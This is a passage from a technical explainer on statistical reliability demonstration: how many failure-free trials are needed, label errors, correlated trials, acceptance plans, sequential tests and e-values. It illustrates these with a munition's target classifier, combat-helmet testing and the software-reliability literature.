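The buyer can instead keep the strict limit for the overall mix and set looser limits for particular combinations of class and condition. Showing at 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 requires 230 encounters without a failure, so testing 20 combinations requires 4,600. The classifier with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would then have a 63% chance of passing all 20 tests. A classifier that misidentified one ambulance in ten would almost certainly fail, but passing would not show that a classifier identifies ambulances as reliably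 as delivery vans. Since a good supplier would still face a substantial risk of rejection, the buyer should probably reserve separate limits for a few classes where an error would be especially serious.

### Errors in the ground-truth labels

Testers score each encounter against a label that records what the vehicle really was. One formula covers both kinds of scoring mistake described earlier, false failures and overlooked ones. Let p be the true failure probability, a the chance that scorers mark a right answer as a failure, and b the chance that they overlook a real failure. Then:

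Measured failure rate = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

If a fraction a of the labels are wrong, a classifier that never fails will still have a measured failure rate of a, so label errors limit how low a failure rate the test can demonstrate. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the vehicles labelled civilian are really launchers, and that the classifier detects 90% of launchers. Even if it never misidentifies a civilian vehicle, it will appear to fail on an average of 0.9 encounters per 1,000. It would have only a 13% chance of completing 2,302 encounters without an apparent failure.

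Testers who know a and b can calculate the true rate, p = (measured rate − a) ÷ (1 − a − b). In practice they know a only roughly. If the measured rate is 3 in 1,000, b is zero and a is between 1 and 3 in 1,000, the true rate could be anything from zero to about 2 in 1,000, so testers cannot tell whether the classifier meets a limit of 1 in 1,000.

Rechecking every apparent failure removes false failures but finds no real failures that were scored as successes, so it can only help the supplier. Scorers should also recheck a random sample of the apparent successes, without seeing the classifier's answers. The sample would have to be large, since showing at 90% confidence that fewer than 1 label in 10,000 is wrong takes about 23,000 rechecked labels without an error.

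It is easier to avoid labelling from images in the first place. An analyst who looks at the same poor image as the classifier may also take a crane truck for a launcher, and because the label and the answer then agree, the test does not count the failure. On a test range, testers can place known vehicles and record where each one stands. Outside a range, even good records leave errors. Researchers can use global tracking systems to label ships in satellite images, for example, but Liu and colleagues report that wrong labels remain a significant problem. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features* proposes a method for training a SAR classifier despite wrong labels. Such methods may produce a better classifier, but they do not correct the labels in the buyer's test.

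### The munition's requirement in full

The buyer's one-line limit can now become a requirement that a test can decide. The figures are illustrative, except for the 1-in-1,000 limit and the 90% confidence level.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Component | The classifier with its weights frozen, running on the munition's own processor. |
| Trial | One encounter, from the moment a vehicle enters the sensor's view until it leaves. Testers reset the software before each encounter, as the munition does in flight. |
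| Conditions | Testers draw encounters at random from an annex that gives the share of each vehicle type and configuration, viewing angle, weather and type of surroundings. The annex includes a category for unlisted civilian vehicles. |
| Misidentification | The classifier fails if it declares a civilian vehicle a launcher at any moment when the munition could act on the declaration. The limit is 1 in 1,000 encounters with civilian vehicles. To pass, it must complete 2,302 such encounters without a failure. |
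| Special classes | For ambulances and for buses, the limit is 1 in 100 each. To pass, the classifier must complete 230 further encounters with each class without a failure. |
| Detection | The classifier must declare at least 80% of launchers. To pass, it must declare at least 86 of 100. |
| False alarms | The limit is one per 50 square kilometres. To pass, the munition must search 116 square kilometres of ground, none of it twice, without a false alarm. |
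| No decision | The munition must not attack without a decision. Undecided encounters stay in every denominator. They count as missed launchers but not as misidentifications. |
| Scoring | Testers record each vehicle's identity before the encounter. They may void an encounter only for a fault on the range that they logged before anyone saw the classifier's answer. Any other doubtful encounter counts as a failure. |
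| Confidence | At least 90% for each limit separately. |

The classifier must pass every test, so if its performance on any one line is at the limit or worse, it has at most a 10% chance of acceptance. Without the detection test, a classifier that never declared a launcher would pass.

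## How many failure-free trials a given failure rate needs

The 2,302 and 230 encounters in the munition's requirement come from the same short formula. When a test allows no failures, its confidence level C is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure-rate limit and n the number of independent trials. Rearranging this and taking natural logarithms (ln) gives the number of trials:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

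For a limit of 1 in 1,000 at 90% confidence, n is −2.3026 ÷ −0.0010005, or 2,301.4, which testers round up to 2,302.

### The rule of three

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n is close to −ln(1 − C) ÷ p. At 95% confidence the numerator is 2.996, or roughly 3. Showing at 95% confidence that a failure rate is below p therefore takes about 3/p failure-free trials, which is known as the rule of three. Conversely, after n failure-free trials, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so 600 failure-free encounters support a limit of 1 in 200. The 3 in both formulas becomes 2.3 at 90% confidence and 4.6 at 99%.

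| Limit on the failure rate | Failure-free trials for 90% confidence | Failure-free trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 22 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 230 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,302 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 23,025 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 230,258 | 299,572 |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.3 million | 3.0 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 23 million | 30 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 230 million | 300 million |
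| 1 in 1 billion | 2.3 billion | 3.0 billion |

Going from 90% to 99% confidence only doubles the number of trials needed, while each tenfold cut in the failure-rate limit multiplies that number by ten. A supplier with 23,025 failure-free trials can claim a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 at 90% confidence, or at most 1 in 5,000 at 99%.

### When some trials fail

A test can still demonstrate a given limit if the component fails a few times, but it needs more trials. For k failures in n trials, the exact upper limit on the failure rate, called the Clopper–Pearson bound, is the value of p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is 1 − C. With k = 0 this reduces to the zero-failure formula, and for larger k a computer finds it numerically. When p is small, the chance of k or fewer failures depends almost entirely on the product m = np. At 95% confidence, one failure gives e^(−m)(1 +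 m) = 0.05, so m = 4.74, and two failures give e^(−m)(1 + m + m²/2) = 0.05, so m = 6.30.

| Failures allowed | Trials for 95% confidence, any small limit p | Trials for a 1-in-1,000 limit, 95% confidence | Trials for a 1-in-1,000 limit, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/p | 2,995 | 2,302 |
| 1 | 4.7/p | 4,742 | 3,889 |
| 2 | 6.3/p | 6,294 | 5,321 |

A long test with some failures can be better evidence of a low failure rate than a short one with none. With five failures in 20,000 encounters, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 1 in 1,900, compared with 1 in 1,000 after 2,995 encounters without a failure.

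Raising the number of allowed failures partway through a test lowers the confidence. Suppose the buyer and supplier plan for 2,302 encounters with no failures, the classifier fails once, and they then extend the test to 3,889 encounters and allow one failure. A classifier with a failure rate at the limit could pass under either plan, and its total chance of passing is 15%. The confidence is therefore 85%, whereas either plan on its own would have given 90%.

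These formulas assume an unlimited supply of possible trials. *Computation of Reliability Statistics for Finite Samples of Success-Failure Experiments* (Joshi, 2023) adapts them to small batches of hardware. If ten units from a batch of 20 pass, the method gives about 89% confidence that at least 90% of the batch works. With an unlimited supply, the same ten passes give that confidence only for a success rate of at least 80%. The gain comes from counting the ten tested units as part of the batch, so it disappears if the test destroys them, as a live firing does. It also doesn't apply to the munition's classifier, because every copy is identical and the uncertainty is about which vehicles it will encounter.

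### Limits per hour

For a component that runs continuously, such as an autopilot, the requirement usually limits failures per hour. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−λT), so the failure-free test time is:

T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ λ

Demonstrating a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours at 90% confidence takes 23,026 failure-free hours, or 2.6 years. The munition's false-alarm test uses the same formula with square kilometres in place of hours. Its limit is one false alarm per 50 square kilometres, so the test must cover 2.303 × 50 = 115.1 square kilometres without a false alarm, which rounds up to 116.

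*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) shows how to convert between failure limits per input and per hour. If software handles K inputs an hour and fails on each with probability p, its chance of failing within t hours is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt), which is close to 1 − e^(−Ktp). The hourly failure rate is therefore Kp. The paper's example is a system that handles ten inputs a second and whose probability of failing during a 10-hour mission must be at most one in a billion. The system handles 360,000 inputs in that time, so it may fail on no more than about 3 inputs in 10¹⁵.

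Ten copies running for 2,303 hours each count the same as one copy running for 23,026 hours if the failure rate does not change with running time. The ten shorter runs would not reveal a counter that overflows after 5,000 hours.

### Using a zero-failure test to set a classifier's threshold

A zero-failure test normally takes the classifier's threshold as fixed. Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, instead use the test to choose the threshold. Their example is self-checkout software that estimates customers' ages so that staff can check anyone who may be too young to buy age-restricted goods. Because missing an under-age customer is a legal problem and stopping an adult only wastes time, the testers run the software on photographs of people under 18 and set the threshold just above the highest age it estimates for any of them, so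 that none gets through. They then measure the share of adults who get through. For the munition, testers would set the threshold just above the highest score of any civilian vehicle and measure how many launchers the classifier still detects.

The formula gives the number of under-age photographs needed. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues round this to 60, 600 and 1,500 for failure-rate limits of 1 in 20, 1 in 200 and 1 in 500 at 95% confidence. They treat these counts as a rule of thumb, partly because some people's ages are harder to judge than others'. They also warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make the result look too good.

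The second worry seems unnecessary if the photographs are a random sample of under-age customers. Exactly 1 in 500 of those customers would have an estimated age above some value, and the threshold ends up too low only if all 1,500 estimates fall below that value. The chance of this is 0.998¹⁵⁰⁰, or 5%, the same as in a test with a fixed threshold.

The size of the test can change which classifier looks better. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues compared two published neural networks, each trained three times from different random seeds. The table gives the share of adults aged 18 to 49 whom each network let through.

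| Under-age photographs in the test | CORAL-CNN | OR-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40–47% | 51–59% |
| 1,550 | 25–35% | 5–21% |

OR-CNN probably lost the advantage it had on the small test because its rarest errors are larger, and only a larger test is likely to include them. A buyer with a strict limit who relied on 60 photographs would have chosen the wrong network.

A single wrong label can also ruin the result. In a set of 215 photographs of people recorded as aged 6 to 17, human judges estimated one person's age at 43 on average, although he was recorded as six. This clear error would raise the threshold from 29 to 43. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues therefore want highly curated test sets. They would discard poor photographs unless similar ones will occur in use, and would reserve for stricter tests any cases that people find too hard. Correcting the labels is essential, but setting aside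 hard cases is risky. If such cases occur in use, the remaining photographs are no longer a random sample, and the demonstrated limit applies only to the easier customers.

### Why 10,000 frames are not 10,000 trials

Suppose a supplier offers 10,000 video frames from 20 flights, and the classifier got every frame right. If the frames were independent trials, they would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1 in 4,300 at 90% confidence. But frames from one flight share the same weather, light and terrain, and many show the same vehicle. If the classifier were always right or always wrong throughout a flight, the supplier would have only 20 independent trials, which support a limit of about 1 in 9 at the same confidence.

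Most cases lie between these extremes. Survey statisticians use the following formula for a sample that comes in equal groups:

Effective number of trials = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here N is the total number of results, m is the number in each group, and ρ is the correlation between two results from the same group. If ρ is 0, grouping makes no difference, and if it is 1, all results in a group are the same. The supplier has 500 frames per flight. If ρ is 0.01, the 10,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,670 independent trials, and if ρ is 0.1, they are equivalent to 196.

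Each trial in the munition's requirement is a whole encounter, which removes much of the problem, but encounters on the same flight still share weather and light. If the 2,302 encounters come from 20 flights, with a correlation of 0.05 within each flight, they are equivalent to about 343 independent trials, enough for a limit of 1 in 150. Spread over 200 flights, they would be equivalent to about 1,500, so testers gain more from extra flights than from extra encounters on each flight.

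The formula is only a rough guide for a test with no failures, because it describes the uncertainty of an estimated average. Testers can't estimate ρ from results that are all successes. They could estimate it from an earlier version of the classifier that made errors, or from the scores behind the answers, which vary even when every answer is right. Without such an estimate, the cautious choice is to count each flight as one trial.

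Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model in which each result may depend on the one before. Let x be the failure probability and λ the chance that a failure follows a failure. (This λ is a probability, unlike the hourly rate above.) The trials are independent if λ equals x. Then:

P(no failure in n trials) = (1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x ÷ (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

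If λ is 0.5, failures come in runs that average two trials. A classifier at the 1-in-1,000 limit has a 32% chance of completing 2,302 trials without a failure, instead of 10%. Testers need about 4,600 trials to restore 90% confidence. If λ is 1, every trial repeats the result of the first, so the classifier has a 99.9% chance of passing however long the test lasts.

Since an assessor will rarely know λ, Salako and Zhao let the assessor express some doubt about independence. They use conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the lowest confidence consistent with a few prior beliefs. If the assessor gives even a small probability to positive correlation, confidence that the failure rate is within the limit rises at first as failure-free trials accumulate, then peaks and falls towards zero. It falls because a long enough failure-free run is very unlikely if trials are independent and the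 failure rate is any given value above zero, whereas a component just over the limit whose trials all repeat the first would produce such a run almost every time. Allowing for negative correlation, where one failure makes another less likely on the next trial, had no noticeable effect.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, find that confidence does not collapse if the software might have no faults at all. An assessor who starts out 70% confident that it has none, and 5% confident that the trials are positively correlated, ends up about 93% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000, however long the test continues. This does not help the munition's classifier, which almost certainly has faults. A few failures among the successes can help, because they show that the trials are not all repeats of the first. A long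 run of later successes can then bring confidence close to 100%, but each failure greatly increases the number of trials required.

The collapse to zero depends on the suspicion that the whole test amounts to one trial. This could happen if the scoring software marks every answer correct or if all the inputs are easy. Testers can check for faulty scoring by secretly including a classifier they know makes mistakes. Milder correlation requires more trials but does not make testing pointless.

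### The infeasibility argument

Even when trials are independent, many systems cannot complete as many as the bottom rows of the table require. Two papers from 1993 argued this, mainly about aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, do not consider that limit unreasonable. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

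Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion probability of failure during a 10-hour mission, which corresponds to a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average for the first failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Demonstrating this failure rate at 90% confidence would take 2.3 times as long without a failure, or about 263 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli think such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

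They also reject two shortcuts. The first is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. By their calculations for six programs, just finding the last fault that has to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to combine separately written versions of the program. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, which no feasible test could confirm.

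Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by calculating how long a system is likely to keep working after a failure-free test. They begin with an assessor who considers every hourly failure rate λ equally likely. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem gives each rate a weight proportional to e^(−λt₀). The chance of surviving another t hours at a given rate is e^(−λt), and averaging this over the weights gives:

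Chance of t more hours without a failure = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has an even chance of running for another 1,000, a 9% chance of running for another 10,000, and a 0.1% chance of another million. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the test would have to last a billion hours. Almost the same result holds for trials. If an assessor initially thought all failure probabilities equally likely, after 2,302 failure-free encounters the munition's classifier would have an even chance of handling the next 2,303 without a failure.

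The authors admit that this starting belief is unrealistic, so they also work out the belief needed to justify a strong claim after a short test. In one of their examples, the system must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. The assessor has to believe before the test that the chance is 46%. The test raises it to 50%, so nearly all the confidence comes from something other than the test.

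One solution, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is to design the wider system so that it does not need such reliable software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software failed on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands.

### Replies to the argument

*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that testing can demonstrate useful failure rates for at least some software. By Ashmore's figures, showing that a failure rate is below one in a million with 99% confidence takes 4.61 million failure-free tests. His automated test environment ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, with most of the time spent checking the answers, so one core would finish in four hours.

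Engineers can test some small programs on every possible input. Ashmore's example takes three 8-bit integers and three yes-or-no flags, which makes about 134 million combinations. He says that 32 cores could test them all within 24 hours, though at his rate it would take less than four hours. Exhaustive testing is impossible for an image classifier, since there are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible greyscale images of even 32 by 32 pixels.

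He also explains why a rough figure is useful. Suppose a system fails if one part fails, which happens 1 time in 100,000, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The backup fails 1 time in 100. Engineers who assume that the program practically never fails will work on improving the first part. But if they can't justify a failure rate lower than 1 in 100 for the program, they should assume that the program and backup fail together 1 time in 10,000, provided their failures are independent. This is ten times as often as the first part fails, so the engineers should improve the program or its backup instead.

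Ashmore's reply does not refute the main argument about real-time software. For a limit of one failure in a million hours, he calculates that engineers would need 4.61 million hours of testing, which he considers barely plausible. Butler and Finelli had already conceded that very low rates are testable when inputs arrive slowly and tests run fast. If each test takes 0.1 seconds, testing to their one-in-a-billion mission requirement takes about 32 years for a system that receives one input an hour, but only 16 days for a system that receives one a month. They exclude systems with such infrequent inputs because engineers do not usually class them as real-time.

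In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stand by their basic conclusion but accept that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that checks the answers are trustworthy. If there is a 1% chance that the checking program would miss every failure, a bad component always has at least a 1% chance of passing, and no number of tests can raise the confidence above 99%. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as the 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 often attributed to them. They think the limit depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

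### Which limits are within reach

The next table shows how long a failure-free demonstration at 90% confidence would take. The times are based on a test range staging 200 independent encounters a day, which is probably optimistic, and on one processor core running tests at Ashmore's rate.

| Limit on the failure rate | Real encounters, 200 a day | Software tests, 320 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 12 days | 7 seconds |
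| 1 in 10,000 | 4 months | 72 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3 years | 12 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 32 years | 2 hours |
| 1 in 1 billion | 32,000 years | 83 days |

Limits of one in a million or lower are therefore feasible for some software, if a computer can both generate realistic inputs and check the answers. The code that blocks attacks outside a permitted area might qualify, because its inputs are mostly coordinates and a second program can check whether each point lies inside. Hourly limits are harder to demonstrate, since showing at most one failure in a billion hours would take 1,000 emulators 263 years at normal speed.

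The munition's classifier could process 2.3 million images in a few hours, but the test needs that many new encounters with vehicles of known identity, and replaying old recordings adds no trials. Unless the supplier can justify using artificial images, the failure rate that can be demonstrated depends on how quickly the test range can stage encounters. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is practical, 1 in 10,000 is expensive, and 1 in a million is out of reach. If every trial uses up a missile, even a limit of 1 in 100 takes 230 firings without a failure.

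## Acceptance plans: the risks to buyer and supplier, and tests that stop early

A zero-failure test protects the buyer, but it can reject a classifier that is much better than required. A classifier that fails on 1 in 10,000 encounters, a tenth of the munition's limit, has about a 21% chance of failing the 2,302-encounter test. A longer test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject such a classifier.

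### The two risks and the curve that shows them

The consumer's risk is the chance that a test accepts a component as bad as the limit. It equals one minus the confidence level, so the munition's buyer has set it at 10%. The producer's risk is the chance that the test rejects a component as good as the supplier's design goal, here 1 in 10,000. (Statisticians also call these Type I and Type II errors, but they disagree about which is which.) For a plan of n trials that allows c failures, with each term from the binomial formula:

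P(pass) = P(0 failures) + P(1 failure) + … + P(c failures)

The operating characteristic curve plots this probability against the true failure rate p. An ideal curve would stay at 100% up to the limit and then drop straight to zero, but that would take infinitely many trials. The table gives points on the curves of three plans for the munition.

| True failure rate | 2,302 trials, no failures allowed | 3,889 trials, 1 allowed | 5,321 trials, 2 allowed |
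|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (design goal) | 79% | 94% | 98% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 63% | 82% | 91% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 32% | 42% | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 (limit) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 in 500 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

All three plans give the buyer the same protection at the limit. The extra 3,019 trials in the longest plan mainly benefit the supplier, whose risk falls from 21% to 2%. For a 90% chance of passing, the supplier's classifier needs a failure rate of about 1 in 22,000 under the shortest plan, but only 1 in 4,800 under the longest. At 200 encounters a day, the longest plan takes 27 days instead of 12, but the extra 15 days may cost less than reducing the failure rate from 1 in 4,800 to 1 in 22,000.

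The contract determines who pays for those days. *Reliability Demonstration Plans*, a chapter of a British defence manual on the Safety and Reliability Society (SARS) website, suggests that the buyer specify only the minimum reliability and the consumer's risk, and that the supplier then choose the design goal and the producer's risk. This division is sensible if the supplier also pays for the trials. If the buyer pays for the test range, the buyer is paying to protect the supplier, although rejecting a good classifier would also delay the buyer.

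Other industries face the same choice. Falk and Meeker (2023), in *Heart Valve Component Fatigue Demonstration Testing*, consider a requirement to show with 95% confidence that 90% of components survive. A test can meet it with 29 components and no fractures, or with 46 components and at most one fracture. If the true survival rate is 99%, the components pass the smaller test 75% of the time and the larger one 92% of the time.

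In *Risk Based Reliability Demonstration Test Planning for Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Dazer, Grundler and colleagues (2022) argue that engineers often neglect the producer's risk. In their example, 90% of gearwheels must survive two million revolutions, and prototype data suggest that about 96% will. A test of 22 gearwheels with no failures allowed would pass this design only 45% of the time. Running 21 gearwheels until they break and using their measured lifetimes would raise the chance of passing to 80%. A classifier's scores also contain more information than a count of right and wrong answers, but testers who used them would have to justify assumptions about how often extreme scores occur.

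### The combat-helmet dispute

The US Army's old penetration test for combat helmets allowed no penetrations in 20 shots with 9-millimetre bullets, five at each of four helmets. In September 2011, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued a plan that allowed up to 17 penetrations in 240 shots at 48 helmets. Representative Louise Slaughter objected in 2012 that the new standard put soldiers at "an unacceptably high risk", and asked the Pentagon's inspector general to review it.

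The old plan had no known statistical basis, according to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Advanced Combat Helmet Technical Assessment* (2013). The new one was based on a "90/90" standard, which requires 90% confidence that at least 90% of shots do not penetrate. A 240-shot test meets this standard if no more than 17 shots penetrate.

The National Research Council's *Review of Department of Defense Test Protocols for Combat Helmets* (2014) compared the operating characteristic curves. The table gives the chance of passing by the binomial formula, and includes a third plan that the Army adopted in 2012. (For a 5% penetration rate, the council prints 38% and 95% for the first two plans.)

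| Chance that a shot penetrates | 0 in 20 | Up to 17 in 240 | 0 in 22, then up to 17 in 218 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90% | Almost 100% | 90% |
| 5% | 36% | 94% | 31% |
| 10% | 12% | 8% | 2% |

At a 10% penetration rate, the new plan is slightly stricter than the old one, even though it allows 17 penetrations. But the helmets in production were penetrated far less often. *A Review of Combat Helmet Acceptance Testing*, a set of slides on the dispute, reports 7 penetrations in about 12,000 shots, or roughly 1 in 1,700. The council used 0.5% as a cautious estimate of the current rate. If a manufacturer let that rise tenfold, to 5%, the new plan would still almost always accept the helmets.

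The council concluded that the new plan might discourage manufacturers from maintaining their current quality. It also found no scientific basis for a 10% limit on the penetration rate. Its analysis supports Slaughter's worry about the plan, though the count of 17 was not in itself the problem. The council recommended that, without evidence linking penetration rates to injuries, a new plan should ensure that helmets are at least as good as those already in the field. It found that the Army's two-stage plan gives manufacturers an incentive to meet that standard.

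The munition's buyer could make a similar mistake. Suppose the current classifier fails on 1 in 20,000 encounters. If a new version fails four times as often, it will still pass the plan with 5,321 trials 91% of the time. A buyer who wants to keep the current performance needs a stricter limit than 1 in 1,000.

A pooled count can also hide where failures are concentrated. The Department of Defense Inspector General warned that helmets could pass even if the penetrations were clustered in one size or test environment. The council added that five penetrations of one helmet mean something different from one penetration in each of five helmets, and recommended counting failed helmets instead of penetrating shots.

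The rules also changed while engineers were testing a newer helmet. The lead engineer, Kathy Halo, called this one of the biggest challenges, according to *Enhanced Combat Helmet Passes New Test Standards* (2013). Changing a plan partway through is statistically safe only if the results so far don't influence the choice of the new rule.

### Wald's sequential test

In the munition's fixed plans, testers decide only after the last trial, or once there are too many failures to pass. A sequential test has a rule that can end it after any trial. The Department of Defense handbook MIL-HDBK-781A, *Reliability Test Methods, Plans, and Environments for Engineering, Development Qualification, and Production*, credits the concept to the statisticians Wald and Epstein. Wald's version, the sequential probability ratio test, compares how likely the results would be at the limit and at the design goal.

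Let p₀ be the limit, g the design goal, and k the number of failures in n trials. The probability ratio is:

R = (p₀ ÷ g)ᵏ × [(1 − p₀) ÷ (1 − g)]ⁿ⁻ᵏ

R is the probability of the observed results if the failure rate equals the limit, divided by their probability if it equals the goal. In the munition's test, each failure multiplies R by 10 and each success multiplies it by about 0.9991. Testers accept the classifier when R falls to a lower threshold B, reject it when R rises to an upper threshold A, and otherwise continue testing.

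The thresholds follow from the two risks. Let α be the producer's risk and β the consumer's risk. Every sequence of results that ends in acceptance is at most B times as probable at the limit as at the goal. Adding up all such sequences gives β ≤ B(1 − α). By the same reasoning, the sequences that end in rejection give 1 − β ≥ Aα. Wald's test treats both as equalities:

B = β ÷ (1 − α) and A = (1 − β) ÷ α

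With both risks at 10%, B is 1/9 and A is 9. If there are no failures, R falls to 1/9 after ln 9 ÷ 0.0009005 = 2,440.02 trials, so testers accept after 2,441. Each failure adds about 2,558 trials to the number needed for acceptance.

| Failures so far | Accept when the number of trials reaches | Reject if the latest failure came no later than trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,441 | – |
| 1 | 4,999 | 118 |
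| 2 | 7,557 | 2,676 |
| 3 | 10,115 | 5,234 |

The true risks differ slightly from the planned ones, because a failure usually carries R well past the upper threshold instead of exactly to it. The producer's risk is about 4.5% and the consumer's is 10.6%. A buyer who insists on a consumer's risk of at most 10% can set B to 1/10, which raises the failure-free requirement to 2,558 trials.

### How long a sequential test lasts

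The fair comparison is with the shortest fixed plan that keeps both risks within 10%, which allows one failure in 3,889 trials. Testers using that plan can also stop early, at the second failure. The table gives the average number of trials for each plan.

| True failure rate | Sequential test | Fixed plan, stopping at the second failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,950 | 3,810 |
| 3 in 10,000 | 3,350 | 3,380 |
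| 1 in 1,000 | 1,870 | 1,880 |

The sequential test saves about a fifth of the trials if the classifier meets its design goal, and almost none if its failure rate is at the limit. The test can also run much longer than average. If the classifier's failure rate is 3 in 10,000, the test has an 11% chance of still being undecided after 4,999 trials.

Planners therefore truncate the test by setting a maximum length and a maximum number of failures. If the munition's testers also reject at the second failure, whenever it occurs, the test ends by trial 4,999. The producer's risk then rises to 7.6%, and the consumer's risk falls to 10.3%. MIL-HDBK-781A truncates all its sequential tests and adjusts the rejection threshold to compensate. It advises managers to budget for the maximum length, so a project may not be able to plan on the average saving.

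The handbook's eight standard sequential plans have discrimination ratios (the limit on the failure rate divided by the design goal) of 1.5, 2 or 3. The true risks to buyer and supplier range from about 11% to 23% in six of the plans and are around 30% in the other two, which are short. All eight assume that failures occur at a constant rate over time, but they also work well for counted trials when failures are rare.

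The British manual reproduces one of these plans, III-D, which has a ratio of 2 and target risks of 10%. For the munition, it would suit a supplier whose design goal is a failure rate of 1 in 2,000. Testers would accept the classifier after about 4,400 trials without a failure, and each failure would add roughly 1,400 trials to that requirement. The test could last as long as 20,600 trials. This test is longer than the example above because a failure rate of 1 in 2,000 is closer to the limit than 1 in 10,000, and so harder to distinguish from it.

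The manual also shows how large the risks of a small test can be. In its example, an artillery fuze has a minimum reliability of about 70% and a design goal of twice as many firings between failures. With seven firings and one failure allowed, the buyer's and supplier's risks are both 32%. Reducing both to 10% takes 60 firings, with up to 13 failures allowed.

### Why repeated checks break an ordinary test

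The thresholds in a sequential test account for repeated checks. Checking an ordinary test several times gives a bad component several chances to pass. The method that Tal, McCollin and Bendell propose in *Reliability Demonstration for Safety-Critical Systems* has this problem. For a failure-rate limit of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, testers can accept the software after 2,995 trials with no failures, 4,742 with one, 6,294 with two, and so on, whichever comes first.

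Tal and colleagues state that the whole procedure has a consumer's risk of 5%, but that is the risk at each point taken alone. The chances of passing add up across the points. By the binomial formula, software exactly at the limit has about a 9% chance of passing at one of the first three. In their simulation, 11 of 100 test histories at the limit ended in acceptance. The method's shorter tests and higher pass rates come partly from this extra risk to the buyer.

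For the munition, accepting at any of the three points in this section's first table would raise the consumer's risk from 10% to 18%. More checkpoints would raise it further. If testers could continue indefinitely and check after every trial, a classifier exactly at the limit would eventually pass.

### E-values and confidence sequences

An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid however often testers check it. It is never negative, and its average is at most 1 if the classifier's failure rate is at or above the limit. It works like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the failure rate is below the limit. If the rate is at or above the limit, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler cannot expect to gain.

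For the munition, testers can use 1/R. Each success multiplies the e-value by about 1.0009, and each failure divides it by 10. At the limit, the average multiplier is exactly 1:

0.999 × (0.9999 ÷ 0.999) + 0.001 × 0.1 = 1

Suppose the gambler plans to stop on reaching 10. The average amount at the end still cannot exceed 1, so the gambler has at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching 10. This result, called Ville's inequality, means that testers can accept the classifier whenever its e-value reaches 10 and keep the consumer's risk at or below 10%. They can check after every trial, pause for lack of money, or add unplanned trials.

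This flexibility makes the test somewhat longer. With no failures, the e-value reaches 10 after 2,558 trials, while a fixed test needs 2,302. With one failure, the e-value needs 5,116 trials and the fixed test 3,889. A supplier who expects no interruptions may prefer a fixed plan, but testers who are likely to look early or extend the test should use an e-value from the start.

A confidence sequence gives an upper limit on the failure rate after every trial, with at most a 10% chance that any limit is ever too low. An ordinary 90% limit has that guarantee only at one sample size chosen in advance. To build the sequence, testers calculate an e-value for each possible failure rate and rule out the rates whose e-values have reached 10. After 5,000 failure-free trials, the sequence gives a limit of about 1 in 1,790, compared with 1 in 2,170 for an ordinary 90% limit.

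The same approach can compare two robot policies, which are programs that control a robot's actions. Engineers give both policies the same tasks and count only those on which exactly one succeeds. If the new policy is no better, it should win at most half of them. The engineers start with a score of 1, multiply it by 1.5 for each win and by 0.5 for each loss, and declare the new policy better if the score reaches 10. Six straight wins are enough, as are eight wins and one loss. A fixed test with the same 10% error limit could use just four such tasks and require the new policy to win all of them, but the engineers could not add tasks after a loss.

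### Retesting after a fix

E-values allow testers to check one component's results repeatedly, but a repaired classifier counts as a new component, so Tal and colleagues recommend discarding the old results and testing it from the beginning. They also suggest testing two versions in parallel, so that one team can continue with the original while another works on a fix. As with any retest, each extra version tested is another chance for a bad version to pass.

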